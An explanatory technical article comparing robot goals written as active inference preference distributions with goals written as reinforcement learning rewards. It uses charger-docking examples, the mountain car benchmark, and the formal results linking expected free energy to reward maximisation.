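# Specifying robot goals as preferred observations instead of rewards

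## What it means to give a robot a preferred observation

Active inference is a framework for building agents, including robots, around a probabilistic model of the world. The agent uses this model to estimate the current state of the world and to choose its actions, both by minimising a quantity called free energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the idea as a theory of the brain, and roboticists have since applied it to arms, humanoids and wheeled machines. Its unusual feature for an engineer is that the designer specifies a goal by writing down which sensor readings or situations should be probable, and the robot acts to bring them about.

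For robots that learn their behaviour, designers more often specify goals through reinforcement learning. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to states, actions or outcomes, and a learning algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns the largest total reward over time.

Both fields borrow words from psychology. In active inference, a "belief", an "expectation" and a "preference" are all probability distributions stored in software, and the words imply nothing about what the robot feels or wants.

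### One task, three ways to write it

Take a wheeled robot that must return to its charger when its battery runs low.

To teach a robot to dock using a reward function, the designer has to assign a number to every stage of the approach. Taghibakhshi, Ogden and West (2021) did this for a John Deere lawnmower in *Local Navigation and Docking of an Autonomous Robot Mower using Reinforcement Learning*. A webcam watched the mower approach its charging station, one neural network located two markers on the mower's body, and a second network turned the marker positions into speed and steering commands. During the approach the reward was negative, and it was lower the further the markers were from where they would appear on a well-docked mower. Once the mower had driven far enough forward, it earned 150 points if both markers were within a small tolerance of the centre of the picture, and zero if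 they were within twice that tolerance. The team used four versions of this rule in succession. The first mainly encouraged forward motion, and by the last the tolerance had shrunk from 0.05 to 0.02 and another constant had grown from 2 to 10. In 90 tests on the real mower, the error in its final position was always less than 4 cm.

Arora, El-Hariry and Olivares-Mendez (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based 6-DoF Maneuvers for Microgravity Intravehicular Docking*, used a longer docking reward, with eight weighted terms, to train a simulated Int-Ball2, a free-flying camera robot from the International Space Station. The terms cover closeness to the dock, speed, progress, two kinds of boundary, and several aspects of how the propellers work. The team expressed the goal itself in a separate test, which required the robot to stay within 2 cm and 2 degrees of the target pose for at least five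 consecutive time steps. When the team deleted a term that penalised unbalanced propeller torque, the success rate rose slightly, from 97.2% to 99.3%, but the robot now relied on a few propellers and left the others largely idle. The deleted term had therefore specified how the robot should dock, which the success test did not measure.

Reward terms that look sensible individually can also conflict. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a study of automated car parking, describes a typical case. If the reward penalises a crooked angle while the car is still far from the bay, the algorithm may learn to stop early or spin on the spot. But the car parks crookedly if the reward ignores the angle until the end.

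The second way to write the goal starts from what the robot would sense if it had succeeded. *Obstacle-Aware Autonomous Coverage and Navigation for Outdoor Robots* (Gargani, Frosi and Matteucci, 2026) describes a maintenance robot that drives to a fixed point in front of its dock, lines itself up using a printed marker, and uses a change in its power state to infer that it has docked. The robot follows a conventional program, not active inference, but a preference can refer to a signal like its power reading. Suppose the sensor has two values, "charging" and "not charging". The designer scores them 4 and 0, then passes the scores through a softmax, a function that exponentiates each score and divides by the total so that the results add up to one. The resulting probabilities, about 0.98 for "charging" and 0.02 for "not charging", are the preference distribution, which fully specifies the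 goal.

In one case, where the aim was to make a beam deform as much as possible, *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) gave rising scores of 0, 1, 2 and so on to rising levels of sensor signal. When a sensor channel should play no part in the goal, all its signal levels got the same score. *Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution* (2020) writes a mobile robot's goal as [1, 0], with all the probability on being at the goal and none on being anywhere else.

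The third way puts the goal into the robot's assumptions about motion. The designer specifies a target position and builds the controller on the assumption, called an attractor prior, that the robot's state moves toward that target. In the simplest version, from *A Novel Adaptive Controller for Robot Manipulators based on Active Inference* (2019), the assumed speed is proportional to the remaining distance. If the target is a charger and the robot is standing still away from it, the robot's state contradicts the assumption, and the controller drives the motors to remove the mismatch. Because this scheme does not plan far ahead, it suits an arm reaching through free space better than a robot with a wall between itself and the charger. *Neuroscience-inspired perception-action in robotics* (2021) acknowledges that once the task takes this form, "the difficulty becomes finding the right attractor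 set."

### The model behind the goal

A preference for "charging" contains no information about how to get charged. That information has to come from the rest of the robot's model.

A robot usually cannot directly observe the facts that matter most to it. It has to infer these hidden states, which include its position, its heading and whether its contacts touch the dock. Its observations are sensor readings, such as a camera image, a wheel count or a power reading. The distinction matters for goals because the robot's owner cares about a hidden state (energy flowing into the battery), while a preferred observation refers to a reading.

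The generative model connects the two. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, give its simplest form:

P(o, s) = P(o | s) × P(s)

The symbol s stands for a hidden state and o for an observation. P(s) is the probability that the model gives to the state before an observation arrives, and P(o | s) is the probability of the observation if that state holds. To plan, the robot also needs a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities are all part of the robot's model of the world, and the real dock and battery may behave differently. If they do, the robot will plan from false assumptions, however well the designer chose the preference.

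For example, suppose the power sensor reads "charging" 90% of the time when the robot is docked, because dirty contacts sometimes spoil the connection, and 1% of the time when it is not. Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to being docked. If the sensor then reads "charging", Bayes' rule raises that probability to about 0.99.

That calculation is trivial with two states, but with the enormous number of states a real robot may face it becomes intractable. Active inference therefore approximates it. The method begins with surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of an observation, −ln P(o), so that improbable readings have high surprise. It then replaces surprise with a quantity that is easier to compute and never smaller, the variational free energy:

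F = Σ Q(s) × ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)] = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

Q(s) is the robot's current belief about the hidden state, the sum Σ runs over all states, and P(s | o) is the exact answer that Bayes' rule gives. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. In the charger example, a robot that ignored the reading and stayed at fifty-fifty would have a free energy of 2.36. Moving to the exact answer lowers this to 0.79, which is the surprise of the reading and the lowest value any change of belief can reach.

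A robot can also reduce free energy by acting, because its movements change its next sensor readings. In the attractor version of the charger task, the model includes the assumption that the robot moves toward the dock, so moving that way makes the readings fit the model.

### How the robot scores a plan

Variational free energy concerns sensor readings the robot has already received. To drive back from the far side of a field, the robot has to compare possible futures, which active inference does using policies and expected free energy.

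A policy in active inference is usually a sequence of actions, such as turn left, go forward, go forward. In reinforcement learning, the same word means a rule that picks an action for whatever state the agent is in. To avoid confusion, Lanillos, Meo and colleagues call the sequence a plan in *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021). They also point out that the computation needed to check every plan grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five possible moves at each step, there are nearly ten million ten-step plans.

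Expected free energy, G, is the score of a plan, and lower is better. For a plan π it takes this form:

G(π) = −E[ln P\*(o)] − E[D(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

E means the average over the readings that the model predicts if the robot follows the plan, and P\*(o) is the preference distribution. The average of ln P\*(o) is the plan's pragmatic value, or extrinsic value, and it is high when the plan should lead to preferred readings. The second average is the information gain, or epistemic value. It compares the robot's belief about the future state before a reading, Q(s | π), with its belief afterward, Q(s | o, π), and is large when the reading would change that belief a lot. Both terms have a minus sign, so a plan scores well by reaching preferred readings, by being informative, or both.

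The same score also splits in another way:

G(π) = D(Q(o | π) ‖ P\*(o)) + E[H(P(o | s))]

Q(o | π) is the distribution of readings the model predicts under the plan. The risk is the divergence of this distribution from the preference distribution. H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The second term, ambiguity, is the average entropy of the readings once the hidden state is fixed. Ambiguity is high for plans that lead to places where the sensors are unreliable. The two formulas agree as long as the belief after each reading is the one Bayes' rule gives.

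The charger example shows them side by side. The robot can either drive to the dock, which the model gives an 80% chance of success, or stay where it is, well away from the dock. The preference is still 0.98 for "charging" and 0.02 for "not charging".

| Plan | Pragmatic value | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the dock | −1.13 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
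| Stay put | −3.98 | 0.00 | 3.92 | 0.06 | 3.98 |

Driving ranks first by a comfortable margin. It receives a small penalty for ambiguity because the sensor in this example is less reliable at the dock than away from it. Sensor quality thus affects the ranking of plans even though the designer never mentioned it in the goal.

The robot turns these scores into a choice with another softmax, over −G multiplied by a precision. In general, precision is the inverse of variance and sets how strongly a prediction error or a preference counts. Here it sets how consistently the robot chooses the best plan. With a precision of 1, the robot drives to the dock with a probability of 96%. If the designer had given "charging" a score of 1 instead of 4, the probability would be 74%. So when the designer chooses the two numbers that define the goal, they also decide how strong the preference is. Torresan,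 Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, call a preference hard when it puts nearly all its probability on one outcome and soft when it spreads the probability over several. A designer can also set a different preference for each time step, which Torresan et al. call goal shaping.

Information gain most clearly separates this score from a plain count of preferred outcomes. A robot unsure of its dock's location has a reason to turn its camera toward the dock's marker before driving, if its model includes the camera and what the marker looks like. For the robot that Gargani and colleagues built, the programmers had to specify a waiting point from which the marker was visible. When a robot is still learning its model, the score also includes terms for information about the model itself, such as how often the power sensor is wrong.

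Treating the goal as already observed and inferring which actions probably led to it is simpler than using expected free energy, but it makes the robot's plans too optimistic. The inference drifts toward futures in which things happen to go well, including lucky events that the robot's actions cannot produce. For example, a robot might count on an open gate because open gates make charging more likely. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem and proves that planning with expected free energy needs a correction for the optimism as well as the terms for information. In three simulated grid worlds, the version with both did better than versions that lacked either.

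### Where the preference can go

The charger example placed the preference on a sensor reading, but there are other options. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four options.

To specify a preference over observations, a designer needs only an example of what the sensors should report when the task is done. For a power reading, the example is one of two values. For a camera, it is a close-up image of the dock, which the designer can take without knowing anything about the robot's internals. But in 2022, Mazzaglia and colleagues remarked that artificial systems had rarely used such preferences, because they are generally hard to match in high dimensions. An image contains many thousands of pixel values, and a shadow or a change in the weather alters a large share of them even when the robot is still parked correctly.

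Designers can instead define the preference over the model's internal states, which for the charger might be an estimated position and heading at the dock. The robot then doesn't have to match pixels, but the designer must either know what the internal states mean or use the model to translate a preferred observation into a preferred state. *Deep Active Inference for Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2020) took the preference for a wheeled robot in a warehouse lab from the internal states that the model assigned to driving along the middle of an aisle. In the charger case, however, a robot that prefers to be at the dock meets its goal by parking there even if no current flows, while a robot that prefers the reading "charging" doesn't meet its goal until it gets that reading.

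A designer can also treat a reward signal as one more observation and have the robot prefer its highest values. The lawnmower, for example, could "observe" its score under the scoring rule and prefer 150. Several research groups have done this to run active inference on standard reinforcement learning tasks. Exponentiating a reward and normalising the result gives a preference distribution. But someone still has to write the reward function, and Mazzaglia and colleagues note that the approach works well only in well-engineered environments.

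The robot can also learn its preferences from its own experience or from an expert. For example, an operator might steer the robot to its charger a few dozen times and let the software find what the ends of those runs have in common. The designer then chooses demonstrations instead of writing a target, and any quirk the demonstrations share could end up in the goal.

### Easier to write, or harder to get wrong?

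Sajid and colleagues argue that reward functions are difficult to craft and that a poorly specified one can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. They claim that active inference "bypasses this problem" by replacing the reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. Other researchers are more guarded. Mazzaglia and colleagues wrote that defining preferences for an artificial agent was "still unresolved for many practical applications", and three years later Torresan and colleagues found that the question of how to specify them had received "hardly any attention". *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025) also observes that most experiments, at least in robot navigation, remain confined to simulation.

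To judge fairly whether a goal is easier to write as preferred observations than as rewards, we have to count everything the designer supplies by hand. Two probabilities look far simpler than eight weighted reward terms, but the designer also supplies other things, such as the sensor model, the transition model, the strength of the preference and any intermediate targets. In one worked example from *Active Inference and Behavior Trees*, the active inference version needed the same number of states and actions as the conventional program it replaced.

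A goal is misspecified when it doesn't match the result the designer wanted, and this can happen to a short goal as easily as a long one. A preference for "charging" avoids one familiar failure of rewards, because it offers no partial credit that a robot could collect by hovering near the dock. But a faulty power sensor stuck on "charging" would fully satisfy the preference, even if the robot isn't charging.

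## The mountain car: the first attempt to do without reward

The mountain car is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, in which a simulated car is too weak to drive straight up a hill. It became the first prominent test of whether a designer could leave out reward altogether when Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) solved it with an active inference agent in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* They concluded that "we do not need to invoke the notion of reward, value or utility."

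The car starts in a valley, whose floor is at position −0.5, and has to park on the hill to its right, at position 1. Halfway up, at position 0, the slope pushes the car back with a force of 1, equal to the engine's maximum. A car that drives directly at the goal therefore stalls. To reach the goal, the car has to reverse up the opposite hill first and use the speed it gains on the way down.

The simplest attractor prior fails because of this detour. A car that expected only to move toward its target would keep driving right and get stuck. *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing* includes a run at full throttle to the right, in which the car never gets over the steepest part. An attractor prior can solve the problem only if the car expects the detour as well as the destination.

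### How the car came to expect the detour

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel wrote the goal as a bell curve over position and velocity, centred on a car parked at position 1. They did not give this distribution to the agent. They used it to build a practice world, in which the force on the car had four parts:

force = slope + friction + outside pushes + σ(a + c)

Here, a is the engine command, and c is an extra push that exists only in the practice world and depends on the car's current position and velocity. The function σ caps their sum at what the engine can deliver. The push c was a second-order polynomial, which adds up position, velocity, their squares and their product, each multiplied by an adjustable coefficient.

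The team then had to find coefficients that would bring the car to its parking place. For any choice of coefficients, they could compute the equilibrium density, which is the probability of finding the car in each state after a long time. An optimisation program adjusted the coefficients to make this density as close as possible to the bell curve. In the finished practice world, the extra push carried the car up the opposite hill and then to the goal without using the engine.

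Next, the agent went through 16 trials in this world with its engine switched off. Each trial began with a random push, and the agent observed how the car moved away from the goal and returned to it. The designers had already given the agent equations of the correct form, so it only had to estimate the coefficients, which it did by minimising free energy using slightly noisy readings of position and velocity. Its model contained no variable for its own actions. By the end, its estimates roughly matched the true coefficients, and it expected the forces around it to carry it to the parking place.

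For the test, the team removed the extra push, switched on the engine and stopped all further learning. The agent still expected to be carried along, but nothing was carrying it. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, give the rule that turns this kind of mismatch into movement. In simplified form, it is:

rate of change of a = −(∂s/∂a) × Π × (s − g)

Here s is the sensor reading, g is the reading the model predicts, Π is the precision of the sensor, and ∂s/∂a is the effect of the engine command on the reading. Suppose the model predicts that the car is accelerating backward, but the sensors show it standing still. The rule then pushes the engine command toward reverse until the readings match the prediction. The agent doesn't have to work out that reversing is useful, but it needs information about which way the engine moves the readings, which the designer also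 has to supply or teach.

In the test, the car backed away from the goal, gathered speed and climbed to the parking place. The ordinary hill had no force to hold it there, so it kept the engine running gently to avoid sliding back down. A repeat run added a smoothly varying random force, like a strong wind. The agent didn't expect any wind, so it used the engine to cancel the force, and the car followed nearly the same path. These were illustrative runs in one small simulation, and they don't give a success rate.

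The result also depended on how precise the agent took its expectations to be. With high precision, the agent acts to remove a mismatch between expectation and reading, but with low precision it revises its expectation to fit the reading, which leaves less mismatch for the engine to remove. As the team lowered the precision, the car first rocked back and forth until it had more speed than it needed. At lower settings it dithered at the bottom of the valley, and finally it stopped trying to climb. The goal was the same in every run, so a designer using this method has to set the precision correctly as well as the goal.

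### Who solved the problem?

The designers had already solved the problem of getting up the hill before the agent began its 16 trials. They specified where the car should end up, and the optimisation program found forces that would take it there. The program could do this only because the designers knew the shape of the hill, the friction and the limit on the engine.

In the equation for the practice world, the engine command and the extra push enter in the same place, as σ(a + c). A designer who had the polynomial could therefore connect it directly to the throttle, and in still air the car would drive to the goal without any active inference. Active inference added the ability to learn the forces from noisy experience and to oppose disturbances that the polynomial didn't include. These abilities are useful for a controller, but they have little to do with whether the designer needs a reward.

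Friston and colleagues anticipated the objection that "we have done all the hard work in creating a controlled environment", and granted that it may be true. They answered that the agent itself never had to optimise its behaviour, only its model of the world. That distinction matters for a theory of the brain, which has to explain what happens inside the animal, but it matters less to an engineer, who has to do the work whether it goes into the agent or its environment.

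In reinforcement learning, the designer could write a reward of +1 for reaching the top and zero everywhere else. This takes one line and requires no knowledge of the hill, but it makes learning difficult because the car receives no reward until it reaches the top, as *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference* points out. In *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning in continuous time*, a simulated network of neurons learned the task through reward in ten runs of 1,000 episodes each. The car was stuck at the bottom of the valley in early episodes and took hundreds of episodes to learn to use the slopes.

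The active inference agent's sixteen trials can't be compared directly with the reward learner's hundreds, because the agent experienced the detour from the first trial, while the reward learner had to discover it. The goals themselves differ little, since a bell curve centred on the parking place contains almost the same information as a reward there. The two are about equally hard to write, and a designer could put either one in the wrong place.

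### Giving the car less of the answer

Later versions of the experiment removed the practice world. Friston and Ao classed the 2009 method as supervised learning, in which a teacher provides the correct behaviour, and set out to solve what they called the "harder problem" of starting only from a label that marks states as attractive or costly. Their car expected its acceleration to follow this rule:

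expected acceleration = slope + cost(position) × velocity

The cost was positive everywhere except around the parking place. A positive cost works like friction in reverse, so the car expected to speed up in whatever direction it was moving. At the parking place, the cost became negative and the car expected to brake. The real friction never changed, so the engine supplied the force needed to produce the motion the car expected. Without any training trials, the car swung around the valley until it reached the parking place and stayed there.

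The designers no longer supplied a route, but they did supply the shape of the landscape, which they assumed the agent had already learned, and a function that assigns a number to each position. That function looks a lot like a reward with its sign reversed, although the agent used it to predict friction and never added it up over time. The strategy also suits this problem unusually well, because a car that keeps gaining speed in a valley has only two hills to climb and soon reaches the right one. A household robot that kept moving until it came across its goal would have many more places to go.

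Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, reduced the goal to a prior over only the final state, which favored being at the parking place with zero velocity. They divided position and velocity into 1,024 combinations and gave the agent five engine settings and 16 time steps. The agent inferred which sequence of settings would make the desired ending probable, and it found the detour in a single trial. It could do so because they had replaced the worked solution with an accurate model of the car and the hill, whose transition probabilities they calculated from the car's equations of motion.

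An agent can also learn that model for itself. In *Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule* (Noel, van Hoof and Millidge, 2021), the agent started with randomly initialised neural networks and learned how the car moved as it drove. It scored its plans with a variant of expected free energy, which favoured actions that would teach it something new. In one version, the only goal was a bell curve around the final state. That version comes closest to the promise of the 2009 paper, since the designer provided neither a route nor a finished model.

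It worked only when the agent planned far enough ahead. The fastest possible route takes about 70 simulation steps. Agents that planned 90 steps ahead reached the goal within the 200-step limit, but agents that planned 60 steps ahead failed. No 60-step plan could reach the goal, and the bell curve wrongly favored swinging forward first. A designer who specifies only the destination still needs a rough idea of how long the journey takes, or enough computing power to plan further ahead than necessary.

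In the other version, Noel and colleagues gave the agent the task's ordinary reward signal, which it used to learn a score for how useful each state was as a step toward later rewards. These scores replaced the hand-written prior. The agents found the best route even when they planned much less than 70 steps ahead, because the scores favoured backing up the opposite hill. The team concluded that a reward function is a simple way to specify a complex prior indirectly. This reverses the 2009 argument that the prior would make reward unnecessary.

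Other teams have also used some knowledge of the solution to write the prior. In *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* (2020), the researchers drove the car up the hill themselves and used the model's internal state at the end of the drive as the goal. *Bayesian policy selection using active inference* (2019) turns the +1 reward into a preference for being at the top after time step 100, which assumes the car can get there by then. Two 2026 papers still use the benchmark. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* repeats the claim that active inference requires no explicit reward function. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* has the agent plan through a few larger regions and computes a value for each state, with the highest values nearest the goal.

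### Value as a result of expectation

Friston's case against reward is also philosophical. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward, and the agent behaves so as to reach states of high value. Friston reverses the order. The agent has prior expectations about which states it will occupy, it acts to fulfil them, and the states it therefore visits often are the valuable ones. He applied the idea to movement in *What Is Optimal about Motor Control?* (2011), and the 2012 paper with Adams and Montague states it as a formula:

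V(s) = ln P(s | m)

V(s) is the value of an observation s, and P(s | m) is the probability that the agent's model m assigns to it. For the robot that assigns probability 0.98 to "charging" and 0.02 to "not charging", the values are about 0 and −4.

Friston, Adams and Montague argue that the usual account is circular. If we say that an animal's behaviour is optimal because it maximises value, and then define value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises, we have explained nothing. They claim that their own account avoids this problem because it lets us ask where the prior expectations came from. Learning sets some, and natural selection sets others over a much longer time.

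This argument has some force against theories of animal behaviour, where a scientist can always invent a reward to fit what the animal did. But a defender of reward can give the same answer, that evolution shaped what animals find rewarding. The argument is even weaker in robotics. There the reward isn't circular, because an engineer writes it as an instruction before the robot acts and can then check whether the robot follows it. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023) prove in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that the two approaches choose the same actions in some settings.

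### Where the prior comes from

The theory depends heavily on its priors, as the reply to a well-known objection shows. The objection is that agents that act to minimise surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* answers that surprise depends on what the agent's model expects. An animal expects to be fed and hydrated, so a long stay in a dark room would become very surprising. This answer works, but only because it puts everything the animal seeks into its prior. Minimising free energy doesn't by itself favour food over darkness, or the top of a hill over the bottom.

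For organisms, the proposed source is evolution. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* calls inherited expectations shaped by natural selection "adaptive priors". An animal that expected to be dehydrated would die before passing that expectation on, so the surviving expectations tend to be ones that keep animals alive.

Friston and Ao write that agents receive their cost function "by evolution or engineering". A robot does not evolve, so its cost function comes from a designer. The 2009 paper makes the same point about the car: "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent."

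Evolution removes bad priors along with the animals that hold them, but a robot can go on fulfilling a bad prior until a person notices. If the designers of the mountain car had centred their bell curve on the wrong parking place, the optimisation program would have built a practice world around that place, and the agent would have learned to expect to be there. The car would have driven to the wrong place and stayed there against the wind. Its prediction errors would have been small throughout, because they measure how far the car is from what it expects, even when that expectation is wrong.

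## Whether a preference says anything a reward cannot

A designer can convert a reward function into a preference distribution, or the reverse, with one line of arithmetic. An agent given rewards and an agent given preferences then use the numbers differently. They still often behave alike, but how often depends on an easily overlooked number in the conversion.

### The conversion

To turn a reward into a preference, the designer exponentiates it:

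P(o) ∝ exp(λR(o))

R(o) is the reward for an observation o, and ∝ means "proportional to". This is the softmax from the charger example, except that λ, which was 1 there, can now be any positive number. It sets the strength of the preference. All outcomes are almost equally probable when λ is close to zero, and nearly all the probability goes to the outcome with the highest reward when λ is very large.

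Taking logarithms reverses the conversion:

R(o) = (1/λ) ln P(o) + constant

When λ = 1 and the constant is zero, this is the formula for value that Friston, Adams and Montague used to argue against reward.

Active inference researchers now openly convert rewards into preferences. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes preferences as exponentiated rewards. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026), Nuijten and de Vries gave their agent an ordinary reward function and exponentiated it. Any mistake in such a reward carries over into the preference.

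Adding the same constant to every outcome's value has no effect on behaviour. As Sajid and colleagues point out, only the differences between outcomes matter, so values of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same preference as values of 12, 11 and 10. Multiplying every value by three does produce a different preference, but an agent that only maximises reward would behave the same, because the same plan would still have the highest average reward.

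The reverse conversion fails when the preference gives an outcome zero probability, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A preference of [1, 0] for being at the goal therefore gives an infinitely bad score to every plan with any chance of missing it. The agent can't distinguish a plan that fails once in a thousand attempts from one that always fails. The designer has to give failure a nonzero probability so that the agent can compare imperfect plans.

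### Matching and maximising

Because of this conversion, Sajid and colleagues call the contrast between rewards and preferences "a false distinction" in one sense. But they hold that matching a distribution differs from maximising a reward. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an agent that matches a distribution tries to reach each outcome in proportion to its preferred probability.

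Suppose a robot can end up docked, near the dock or away from it, and the designer values these outcomes at 2, 1 and 0. The robot's sensors always reveal which state it is in, so there is no ambiguity and its expected free energy equals the risk. The robot has two plans. Under the first, it always docks. Under the second, it docks 80% of the time and otherwise ends up away from the dock.

| λ | Preference for docked, near, away | Risk of always docking | Risk of docking 80% of the time |
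|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.408 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 | 0.051 | 0.751 |

Lower risk is better, so with λ = 1 the robot ranks the unreliable plan first. That plan is worse by the designer's values, with an average of 1.6 instead of 2. With λ = 3, the order reverses.

Da Costa and colleagues give a way of splitting the risk that explains the reversal. After the conversion from reward, it becomes:

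risk = constant − λ × average reward − entropy of the outcomes

Entropy lowers the risk, so an uncertain outcome counts in a plan's favor. The unreliable plan has an entropy of 0.50 and earns 0.4 less reward on average, so it has the lower risk when 0.4λ is less than 0.50, or λ is below about 1.25. Raising the precision with which the robot chooses between plans wouldn't help, because the robot would then pick the lower-risk plan more consistently, and at λ = 1 that is the wrong plan.

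Even λ = 3 doesn't remove the effect completely. The preference still gives "away" a probability of 0.002, so a plan that ends there once in a thousand attempts has a risk of 0.049, slightly lower than the 0.051 for a plan that never ends there. This hardly matters if ending "away" only means missing a charge, but matters a great deal if it means falling down a staircase.

λ is therefore part of the goal, and a designer who has written only the values 2, 1 and 0 hasn't finished specifying it. Torresan and colleagues, who compared hard and soft preferences in a grid world, likewise say that the distribution sets both the goal and how strongly the agent wants it. Other researchers have measured the effect of preference precision on a real tabletop robot.

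If the outcome of every plan is certain, all the entropies are zero, and the plan with the lowest risk also has the highest reward, whatever the value of λ. Minimizing risk and maximizing reward can lead to different plans only when outcomes are uncertain, as they usually are for a robot outside a simulation.

### Goals that need a spread of outcomes

Sometimes a designer wants a mixture. Suppose a security robot should spend 70% of the night in a hall and 30% in a storeroom. In standard reinforcement learning, the quantity to maximise is a weighted sum, as *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) sets out:

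J = Σ r(s, a) × d(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and d(s, a) is the share of time the agent spends doing so. If either the hall or the storeroom earns more reward, the best plan is to spend the whole night there. If both earn the same, every way of dividing the night between them is equally good. So no pair of fixed rewards makes a 70/30 split the only best plan.

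*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists several other goals that don't fit this weighted sum, including imitating an expert, pure exploration and avoiding risk. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) notes that an objective that depends on the shares of time in a more complicated way may have no equivalent fixed reward for states and actions. A target distribution can therefore express a goal that a simple reward cannot. A designer can sometimes overcome this limit by including a clock or a record of past visits in the robot's state, so that the reward can depend on them.

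Active inference shares this advantage with reinforcement learning, whose researchers have developed their own methods for such goals. Sajid and colleagues mention one that matches the states an agent visits to a target distribution.

The usual form of expected free energy does not make the robot patrol either, because it compares the prediction with the preference separately at each time step. Suppose the robot knows exactly where it will be at every step and has a preference of 0.7 for the hall and 0.3 for the storeroom. Staying in the hall gives a risk of 0.36 per step. Spending seven steps in the hall and three in the storeroom gives an average of 0.61, so the robot stays in the hall, just as a reward maximiser would. The designer would have to give the robot different preferences at different times to get the patrol, or define the preference over the share of the night spent in each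 room.

### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues worked out when an active inference agent chooses the same actions as an ideal reward maximiser. They assumed that the agent knows the reward function and how its actions change the world, and that it computes its beliefs exactly. They then let λ grow without limit, which they call the zero-temperature limit. In this limit, the entropy term becomes negligible next to the reward, so the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie for the highest expected reward and the agent can observe its state directly, it picks the one with the most varied future states.

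However, the agent has to consider the right plans as well as score each one correctly. The standard scheme scores fixed sequences of actions. It converts the scores into probabilities, adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the largest total. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this maximises reward when the agent looks one step ahead, but not when it looks further.

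Suppose a robot has two moves left and can use either of two docks. On the way to the front dock, a slope carries it left or right with equal probability, and it then has to turn the other way. The back dock works 70% of the time. Any fixed sequence for the front dock, such as "forward, turn left", succeeds only half the time, so the standard scheme chooses the back dock. But a robot that chose its turn after seeing where it had landed would reach the front dock every time. The standard scheme also lets the robot look after its first move, but by then it has already gone to the wrong dock.

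A newer scheme, called sophisticated inference, avoids this mistake. It starts with the last decision and finds the best action for every state the robot might be in. It then uses those results to find the best actions one step earlier, and so on back to the present. In the zero-temperature limit, this is the same as backward induction, and Da Costa and colleagues prove that it maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

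The result also extends to agents that have to infer their state from sensor readings, but only if the inference is exact. In practice, sophisticated inference generally uses approximations, so how well it maximises reward depends on their accuracy.

A very large but finite λ also isn't quite the same as writing [1, 0, 0] for the three docking outcomes. A robot that can't dock still prefers being near the dock to being away from it under the large λ, whereas the two are equally bad under [1, 0, 0].

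### Paying the robot for information

When a robot can't see its state directly, λ also sets how much information is worth. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows that an agent using expected free energy behaves as if it received this reward at each step:

task reward + (1/λ) × information gain

In the docking example, the robot always sees where it has ended up, so the information gain equals the entropy of the outcomes. The plan that always docks scores 2. The unreliable plan scores 1.6 + 0.50/λ, which is higher when λ is 1 (2.10) and lower when λ is 3 (1.77). The information bonus is peculiar because the robot learns only whether it has docked, which it would not need to find out under a more reliable plan.

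Information is more useful if the robot can act on it later. Wei compares three planners that all update their beliefs as observations arrive but make different assumptions while planning. An ideal reward maximiser takes into account that it will learn more and can change course. It needs no information bonus, because it already values information for the extra reward it makes possible. A naive planner seeks the same reward but plans as if it will learn nothing more. The standard active inference planner makes the same false assumption, but it also receives the information bonus, which partly compensates for the error.

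Wei's main result limits the regret, which is how much reward each planner loses compared with the ideal one:

naive regret ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (C + 1)γR_max I/(1 − γ)²

active inference regret ≤ the naive limit − (C + 1)I/(1 − γ)

I is the average information gain while following the ideal plan, and R_max is the largest reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. C limits how much more often the planners reach a given situation than the ideal planner does, and ε measures how bad the ideal planner's actions look by the naive planner's own estimates. The bonus lowers the upper limit on the loss by an amount proportional to the information gain, but this doesn't prove that the actual loss is smaller.

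The result also rests on strong assumptions. Wei assumes that the active inference planner's estimates are no further from the ideal planner's choices than the naive planner's are. A second assumption is that every step gains at least 2 nats of information (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). The answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most 0.69 nats, and finding out which of three places the robot is in gives at most 1.10. A gain of 2 nats requires at least eight possibilities, so neither the charger example nor the docking example meets the second assumption. Wei describes the assumptions as conservative and notes that all three planners behave similarly once there is little left to learn.

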